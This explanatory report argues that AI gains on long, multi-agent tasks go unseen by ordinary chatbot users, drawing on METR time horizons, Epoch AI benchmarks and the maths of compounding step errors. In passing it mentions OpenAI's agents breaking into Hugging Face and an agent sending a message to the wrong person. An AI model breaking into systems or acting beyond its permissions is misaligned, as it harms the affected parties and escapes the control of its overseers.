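# Why gains in AI capability on long, multi-agent tasks go unseen in everyday use

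## What does it mean to say that AI progress is hidden from ordinary users?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, often at a price per token. People can use the same model in different ways. One person might type a question into a chat window about how long to roast a turkey and read the reply a few seconds later. A software developer might ask the model to rebuild an existing program from scratch, give it tools for running code and searching files, and come back a day later. In the meantime, the model has written code, run it, read the error messages and tried again, possibly thousands of times.

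Since early 2025, some journalists, researchers and people inside AI companies have argued that the most important progress in AI shows in work like the developer's and hardly at all in conversations like the one about the turkey. Most people use AI only for such conversations so, on this view, they have no good way of noticing how fast the technology is moving and may badly misjudge what it can do.

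### Agents, harnesses and time horizons

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking actions and reacting to the results. It needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that supplies the tools, stores notes between steps, passes on the instructions and calls the model in a loop. The loop stops when the job is done or when the system has used up its compute budget, which is the limit on tokens, money or time for one task.

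A harness can also run several agents on one job. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built a system called ARTEMIS that does this to look for security holes in computer networks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 438* (2025). A supervising agent, or orchestrator, splits up the work and writes instructions for any number of subagents, each of which takes one part and reports back. The researchers tested ARTEMIS on a real university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside ten human security professionals and six existing agents, and it performed at the professionals' level. In its standard form, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused the job. Another agent, Incalmo, stalled early and found nothing. Anyone who had tried only those two would have concluded that AI was useless for this work.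 Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance out of it elicitation.

The usual measure of how well AI handles long tasks is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of well-specified tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported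 that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. The long tasks that interest METR are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

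So a "long" task doesn't have to involve a long wait. Clark asked Claude Code for a simulation of predators and prey in a computer-generated landscape, and it took about five minutes. A decade earlier, he had spent several weeks building the same thing while teaching himself to program, and he guessed that an experienced hobbyist would need several hours.

### From "invisible" progress to a "growing gap"

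At the end of 2024, several newspapers reported that AI progress had slowed. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model with record scores on difficult technical tests, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in Time in January, Lovely (2025) argued that progress had continued in places where most people never look. In a year, the top score on a test in which agents repair real faults in open-source software had risen from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent. Meanwhile, everyday users still encountered invented facts and silly mistakes. Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would "tune out" progress they could not see at first hand, and would be unprepared for what came next.

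Much of Lovely's evidence had nothing to do with long tasks, however. One of the main examples was a set of PhD-level science questions, on which models had gone from barely better than guessing to better than human experts in under two years. Those are single questions with single answers. Most people missed the improvement because they do not ask such things. On long work the evidence of the time was rather mixed. In a METR comparison that Lovely cites, agents beat human experts at machine-learning tasks when both had two hours, but with more time the median engineer won, although the best agents still beat over a third of the experts at eight hours. (Time has since removed a reference to a further paper, which MIT retracted.)

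By the end of 2025, the argument had shifted to coding agents. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cited a report that OpenAI was finding its model improvements made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, and called this unsurprising because existing models already answered ordinary questions well enough. The year's gains were most noticeable in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. Clark wrote the same week that the advances were "mostly hidden from you" unless you had the time and curiosity to look for them. He predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who work with the best systems would feel they lived in a parallel world.

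Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, made the best-known statement of this idea in a post on X on 9 April 2026. He saw a growing gap in understanding between people who had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and judged AI by its blunders, and people who paid for the latest coding agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. The core of the post, reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026), is that a company's free voice assistant will fumble very simple questions while its best coding agent works for an hour and coherently restructures an entire body of code.

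Karpathy gave two reasons for the unevenness. First, developers improve models by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and this works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success automatically. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but nobody has an equally clear test for a good letter of condolence. Second, business customers pay well for technical work, so the companies put most of their people on it. A subscription alone will therefore not close the gap, because someone who pays $200 a month and asks for advice or a polished paragraph is still using the model where it has improved least.

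Karpathy's account is more interesting than most because he had recently been a skeptic. In October 2025 he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, to take another decade, and he complained that demonstrations and benchmarks exaggerated what models could do (Fortune, 2025). By the following March he had more or less stopped writing code by hand. But he is also an extreme case. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, which reported on the post, he spends 16 hours a day directing swarms of agents. He joined Anthropic a month after the post.

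Caulfield (2026) later described much the same gap in *What working with agents is like (for educators who don't know)*, writing that many people who discuss AI in education have a 2024 understanding of it. His project uses AI to collect the actions of American presidential administrations from news reports and to rate more than 30,000 events for significance and controversy. He had tried several times to describe how he works, but gave up because he didn't know where to begin.

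### Three claims that run together

Writers on this subject tend to move quickly between three claims. The first is that recent gains in AI fall mainly in long tasks and in work by teams of agents. The second is that ordinary users do not see those gains. The third is that people therefore misjudge how capable, and above all how dangerous, AI has become. Each claim could be true without the one after it.

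Even if the claim about technology is right, ordinary users might still see the gains by trying a longer task, watching a colleague, or using things that agents have made. The simulation that so impressed Clark took him one evening of play. Technical and ordinary work also overlap more than they seem to. *The AI perception gap*, a 2026 blog essay by the founder of a company that automates paperwork, reports that the company first had an agent do customers' paperwork directly, with passable results. According to the essay, performance jumped when the agent instead wrote programs to do the paperwork. This is one firm's account of its own product, but if the method works widely, much office work could benefit from gains that seem limited to programming, and more people could notice them.

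Users can also miss progress for reasons unrelated to long tasks, as Lovely's science questions show. Evidence that people haven't kept up with the latest models therefore doesn't, by itself, show where the models have improved.

The step from experience to judgment is the weakest in the argument. Hardly anyone has operated a nuclear reactor, yet people manage to hold reasonable views on reactor safety because they can draw on inspectors, accident reports and the press. The same can happen with AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) found after a few weeks away from work that AI products were marginal in most people's lives. Yet many people brought up the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They had learned of a serious event without ever having used such an agent. Lambert adds that they did not know what to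 make of it, so they were alerted to the event but could not judge how worried to be.

Seeing the gains also doesn't ensure that people will embrace AI or judge it accurately. Axios describes "power users" who run agents around the clock, "doubters" who know AI as a glitchy chatbot, and "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is going, and want no part of it. Resisters differ from power users, but not because they don't know what agents can do. People who know agents well can also overrate them, particularly if most of their experience comes from the kind of work agents do best.

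Lovely's essay gives the least support to its claim about judgment, which is the claim its argument most depends on. The muted coverage of o3 suggests that the press had missed something, but it does not show that officials had misjudged the risks or that using the model themselves would have improved their judgment.

### Task, product and release

"Hidden" also covers several different situations, and what would bring a gain into view depends on which of them a person is in.

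Often the user's tasks do not require the new ability. Transformer gives the example of asking who the oldest president is. Once a model reliably gets that right, no later model can do visibly better, however good it has become at restructuring large programs. Paying for a more expensive plan would not reveal the improvement. To see it, the user would have to give the model a different sort of work and know enough about that work to tell a good result from a plausible bad one.

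In other cases the task would show the difference, but the user's product or price plan does not include the better system. ChatGPT's voice mode was a clear example in April 2026. Willison pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model from the GPT-4o generation, and that it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when he asked. People naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the most capable one. A plan can also include a strong model but allow it too little compute for day-long jobs. Users in this position can see the gain by switching products or paying more, but only if they know a better option exists.

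Finally, the company may not have released the model, or may have released it only to a few. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, it at first gave access only to selected organisations so that they could help close security holes. In Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*, Clark called Mythos "not a special model" and expected other companies to have equally capable ones soon, with open Chinese versions within a year and a half. If he is right, a restricted release delays the public from seeing a new ability by some months.

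The delay may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many employees no longer think these models can be released safely. Outsiders cannot test this directly, but some of what the unreleased models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Ordinary users can read about the proof, but they cannot try the model on their own problems or learn how often it fails.

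According to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Karpathy guessed in October 2026 that about 5,000 people have access to the strongest AI systems inside the laboratories. He put the number who do complex work with the best public models at some 20 million, and the number who occasionally chat with a free one at one to two billion. These are rough personal estimates, but the first group can hardly be large.

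Mills reports that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company may hold models back, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies stop releasing their most advanced models, even developers who pay for the best coding agents will be judging AI by a weaker model than the best one in existence, as users of free chatbots do now.

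## Are recent models improving faster on long tasks than on short ones?

Researchers don't need to know how people use AI to investigate whether its recent gains are mainly on long tasks. Because of how METR calculates its time horizons, a rise in them does not by itself mean that models are improving faster on long tasks than on short ones. These time horizons have grown very fast, and they are the evidence usually cited by people who think recent gains are mainly on long tasks.

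### How a time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They added 66 shorter tasks to two existing collections of software and research tasks, so that the full set ranged from tasks that take a person one second to tasks that take 16 hours.

Once people and models have attempted the tasks, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In simplified notation, if a person needs time *t* for a task and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success is

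1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half whatever β is, which is why *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the shorter length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

Suppose the best horizon rises from five hours, roughly its level at the start of 2026, to 27 hours, while β stays at 1. The success rate would rise from 97 to 99 per cent on tasks that take a person ten minutes, from 83 to 96 per cent on one-hour tasks, and from 17 to 53 per cent on 24-hour tasks. Someone with ten-minute tasks would see almost no difference, while someone with day-long tasks would see a model that usually failed start to succeed about half the time. Yet the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure, would rise by a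 factor of 5.4 at every length, so by that measure the model would have improved equally on all tasks.

So the time horizon can grow quickly even if models improve equally on short and long tasks. The improvement is easiest to see on tasks near the limit of what models can do, and that limit has moved from minutes to about a day.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

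Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the range was so wide because models were solving nearly everything in the collection, it had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. Replacing the guesses with measurements is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

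In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and some more open-ended ones. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

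The recent pace is much faster than the long-run trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. The endpoints of one hour and 27 hours imply a doubling roughly every four months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the comparison is rough because the endpoints come from different sets of tasks.

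The doubling time is much more certain than the 27-hour horizon. METR's task lengths leave out everyone who tried and failed, and METR treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

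The reanalysis could not rule out one error, that METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and METR is understating recent growth.

Cotra's forecasts show the risk of reading too much into a single measurement. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. In November, the new tasks gave a figure of 27 hours, close to her original guess.

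Results on tasks that need judgment are much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear this bar without being one METR would use. METR's Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

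Scoring a philosophical argument is a short task. If models do worse at it than at a day of programming, task length can't fully explain the difference.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but did not claim a similar step on other work. Even this narrower conclusion rests mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

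### Which measures sped up

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress on four measures. Two were METR's time horizon and Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The other two were indexes Epoch built from mathematics problems and from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

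For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each one predicted the later results, mainly over the following six months. These ranged from a straight line, meaning steady progress, to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. On the time horizon, the general index and the mathematics index, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so Epoch does not give a precise rate.

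WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggests that this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models to work under those conditions. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could have gone undetected.

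These results don't divide neatly into long and short tasks. Progress sped up on the mathematics index, which consists of separate problems with one answer each, from school competitions up to research level, though the hardest would take a mathematician a long time. WeirdML involves programming, the work agents are best known for, but progress on it did not speed up. The accelerating measures seem to have in common that models can use a lot of computation on them and that developers have trained models for that kind of work.

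Epoch warns that the three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where most tasks are verifiable. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check, and Epoch would like to add tests from other fields. This kind of study can't show whether a model's legal advice or condolence letters have been improving faster than before.

### Work that lasts for days

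A 27-hour horizon is an estimate from a curve, but *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, tests very long work directly. Models have to recreate whole programs without internet access or the original source code. The 25 programs include file utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. Each recreation has to produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests that the model never sees.

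One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes the same job would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an obscure case in a command for editing dates, which Epoch counts as near-perfect.

At 40 hours a week, two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, several times longer than the best time horizon that METR reported half a year later. These figures are compatible because a time horizon averages over many kinds of task, and this task suits agents unusually well. The original program fully specifies what the new one should do, so an agent never has to guess what a customer wants or decide which features matter. The estimate of human time also has a very wide range.

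The programs are open-source, so the models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch screened for this. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably isn't the main explanation for their successes, although Epoch can't rule out that it helped.

Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks across all the programs, the highest score reported in the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Import AI (2026) quotes the test's designers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. So the gain over the year came partly from models managing larger programs than before.

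How much testers spend strongly affects whether they see this kind of gain. Many programming tests stop a model after $1 to $10 of computation. A $10 limit would have covered about 4 per cent of the cost of Opus 4.7's work on gotree. One run on a larger program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a second set of long tests, covers more kinds of work. It comes from ByteDance Seed, the research arm of the Chinese company that created TikTok, and contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, formal mathematics, games and professional work such as finance and law. Experts needed 57 hours per task on average. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task, for 12 hours each time. During a run, the model could test its work, submit it for grading, read the feedback and try again.

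Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed a simple curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the agent has been working, *S*max is the highest score it approaches, and *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. The fit was extremely close for all five models, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours accurately predicted the rest of the run. Scores on single tasks were far less regular, with long flat stretches, sudden jumps and occasional drops.

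On this curve, a large difference between two models can be invisible at the start. Suppose two models both approach a score of 60, with β equal to 1, but one needs four hours to get halfway and the other needs two. After a minute, both have scored less than one point, so a person who tried them briefly on the same difficult job would have no reason to prefer either. After four hours, the slower model has 30 points and the faster one has 40.

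*EdgeBench* reports that the speed at which agents learn during a task has doubled roughly every three months, which is close to METR's doubling time despite the different tasks and measure. But this trend covers less than a year of models, and the designers chose tasks with plenty of feedback to study how agents learn from it. An employee who writes a strategy paper may wait months to learn whether it was any good, and an agent in that position could not improve its work in the same way.

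### Unrealistic tasks and the 50 per cent standard

METR's graph is one of the most widely shared graphs in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People often post it and suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. The most common objection is that automatically scored tasks are too tidy to support that conclusion.

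Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this case with figures from inside AI companies. He compares them with an extrapolation of METR's trend, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's work is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's is about nine minutes. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

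The gap is real, but its size depends on what one compares and on the choice of an 80 per cent standard. Naam's comparison derives the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch's general index into time horizons, so it is not a METR measurement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the results from data OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks without human help when the work would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of very roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. This tenfold gap is a good reason not to apply METR's figure directly to ordinary work.

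Some of it may reflect the assignments instead of the agents. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's collection, but employees also give agents jobs that are unclear, depend on information the agent doesn't have, or turn out to be impossible. If a quarter of all assignments are like this, no agent can reach an 80 per cent success rate. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum on objections to his argument.

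Agents' success inside OpenAI also depends on more than the length of the task. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users, though both are technical work and the second is programming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tried on its own staff's work met the standard it expects of employees.

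METR has responded to the objection by adding open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI tests, welcomed the change and said that much more work is needed.

Critics also object to the 50 per cent standard, since nobody would employ an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. How serious this is depends on whether someone can easily tell a success from a failure. If an agent produces a correct formal proof half the time and a computer checks each attempt, the user can rerun the agent until a proof passes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that for some goals, such as a scientific breakthrough, even a very low success rate would be transformative. But if the result is a legal opinion that the client can't assess, a 50 per cent success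 rate is close to useless, and an 80 per cent one may not be much better.

METR's 80 per cent horizon partly answers the objection, but it doesn't measure how long a task a model can do with 99 per cent reliability, which many jobs need. METR would need many attempts to measure that well, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Small improvements in the accuracy of each step have a large effect on long tasks, so the horizon at high reliability can change quickly.

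### Putting short and long results side by side

Successive models' score gains on short and long tasks are hard to compare because many short tests can no longer measure much improvement. On the PhD-level science questions that Lovely described, models had already passed human experts by the end of 2024. Once a model scores 95 per cent, its successors can gain at most five points, and some of those may depend on questions that contain mistakes. A long test on which the best model scores 56 per cent leaves far more room for improvement. If the long score then rises by 20 points and the short one by two, the difference is only weak evidence that the models improved more on long tasks.

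Error rates give a fairer picture than success rates. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of wrong answers, even though the gain sounds modest.

Ratings from websites where people choose the better of two chatbot replies aren't capped at 100 per cent, but they can also miss progress on long tasks. If both replies to a simple question are correct, voters can only choose by tone, layout or length. A model that has become much better at week-long programming jobs will therefore win few extra votes. Its rating could stay flat despite that progress, or rise only because its style had improved.

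Epoch's mathematics index combines tests of different difficulty, so research-level problems can still separate models that solve all the school-level ones. A statistical model assigns each problem a difficulty and each AI model an ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. Progress on single questions sped up on this scale, so at least in mathematics, progress on short tests seems to have stalled largely because the questions are too easy.

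OpenAI's internal results allow a more direct comparison because they cover two task lengths over the same seven months, and neither is close to the maximum success rate. The first two columns of figures below are the success rates EconoTimes reports, and the others are calculated from them.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by | Share of failures removed |
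|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 30% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 25% |

In percentage points, agents improved about equally on longer and shorter tasks. The success rate and the odds of success grew proportionally more on the longer tasks, while failures fell by a larger share on the shorter ones. Staff may also have given agents harder work in October than in March because the agents had become better, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

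No column is the correct one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects AI tests in general. A higher score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better, because a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. Answering questions such as whether AI is accelerating requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, and test scores don't provide one.

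Time horizons are measured in hours, which people understand, but here too equal steps can represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

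This undermines some of the earlier part of METR's graph more than the recent part. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, and Fithian found that above that length, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. But the tasks in that analysis came from METR's older collection, which had few tasks longer than a working day, so it cannot show whether the same holds up to 27 hours.

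## Why does a small gain in reliability make a large difference on long tasks?

A long task usually consists of many smaller ones, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that an AI model that barely improves on single questions may therefore become able to finish far longer tasks. Tests made of short questions can thus make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

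### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *t* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its step accuracy. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. It completes the task only if it gets every step right, which happens with probability

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*t*

To find the length of task that the model completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*t* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

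*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When *p* is close to 1, the 50 per cent length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can do.

| Step accuracy | Errors per 1,000 steps | 50% length (steps) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 34 | 82% | 2% |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 90% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 95% | 37% |
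| 99.8% | 2 | 346 | 98% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 99% | 82% |

When step accuracy rises from 99 to 99.8 per cent, the task length at which half of attempts succeed grows from 69 steps to 346, and the success rate on a 200-step task rises from 13 to 67 per cent. Someone who only asks for single steps would need to check about a thousand answers to see the number of mistakes fall from ten to two.

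Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.8 per cent adds only 0.8 points, but it removes four out of five errors. A similar gain from a lower starting point does much less. At 90 per cent step accuracy, a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 6.6 steps. At 91 per cent, that length rises only to 7.3 steps, whereas going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it. For task length to keep doubling, step accuracy has to rise from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent, with each gain half the size of the last. A graph of step accuracy would therefore flatten while task length grew exponentially.

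This shows how large gains on long tasks could go unnoticed by people who do short ones. It doesn't show that recent gains came about this way, because models may also have learned to do steps they previously couldn't do at all. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, credits progress to better reasoning and tool use as well as greater reliability in carrying out tasks.

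### What repair adds

Agents do repair some of their mistakes. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error message can go back and change the faulty line. If an agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors, a step ends up right either because the first attempt was right or because the agent fixed it. The effective step accuracy is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

With *p* at 0.99 and *r* at 0.8, this comes to 0.998. Better self-checking thus produces the same jump from 69 steps to 346 without changing how often the first attempt is right. A person who sees only first attempts would not notice the improvement. Raising *r* further, to 0.9, doubles the number of steps.

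The model leaves out the harm that checking can do. If an agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right, and checking fixes 80 per cent of its errors but also turns 1 per cent of its correct steps into errors, its step accuracy falls to 98.8 per cent. This happens because the agent has 99 correct steps for every wrong one.

Sinha and colleagues saw something similar when they told models to recheck their earlier answers. Some models did better at first but ran out of context (the text a model can take into account at once) sooner. Others hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as one of the field's main negative findings that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. Programmers' tests provide such evidence, which probably helps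 explain why agents do so well on long programming jobs.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover when they do get feedback. It tested five models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, such as logistics and finance. On the shortest tasks, agents fixed about 88 per cent of failed checks within seven further tries. On the longest tasks, which take about 16 times as much work and depend most on repair, they fixed 73 per cent. In the repair model, fixing 88 per cent of failures lets agents complete tasks about eight times longer, while fixing 73 per cent lets them complete tasks less than four times longer.

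Many of these agents also stopped too early, a failure that neither *p* nor *r* describes. Among failed runs on the longest tasks in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54 per cent ended with less than a quarter of the goals met and over half the permitted tool calls unused.

Some errors go unnoticed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small slip, such as a missing filter in a table, can persist because later steps reuse the table as if it were correct, so the final result is internally consistent but wrong. Other errors are obvious but can't be undone. In a run of 98 actions that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses as its main example, only two changed anything in the outside world: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. It could presumably change the name back, but it couldn't undo the recipient's having read the message.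 If a fifth of an agent's errors can't be undone, *r* can never exceed 0.8, and even perfect checking can make the tasks it completes at most five times longer.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models have a constant step accuracy by designing a task that was difficult only because of its length. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and versions of Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. At first, they did not let the models write out their reasoning.

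All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, the largest Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent, it would not have reached that point until turn 69, but the turn-by-turn results show that its accuracy fell. Larger models lasted considerably longer, though a test of only the first turn would have shown almost no difference between most of the models.

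The decline came partly from the growing length of the conversation and partly from the models' own errors. The researchers separated the two by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long history almost perfectly if it was correct, but they too did worse after seeing mistakes. This may be because training teaches models to continue a text in the same manner, and the most natural continuation of a transcript full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

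An agent that recovers from a mistake but leaves it in the transcript may be more likely to make another. This makes no difference under the compounding formula, which counts a task as failed at its first error, but it matters when an agent can repair its errors or succeed despite a few, as in most real work.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers.

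Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of numbers that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could not get past six numbers. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the scores still illustrate how compounding works. By the formula, 120 steps require a step accuracy of 99.81 per cent and 2,176 steps require 99.99 per cent, so a gain of less than a fifth of a percentage point lets a model complete a task 18 times as long.

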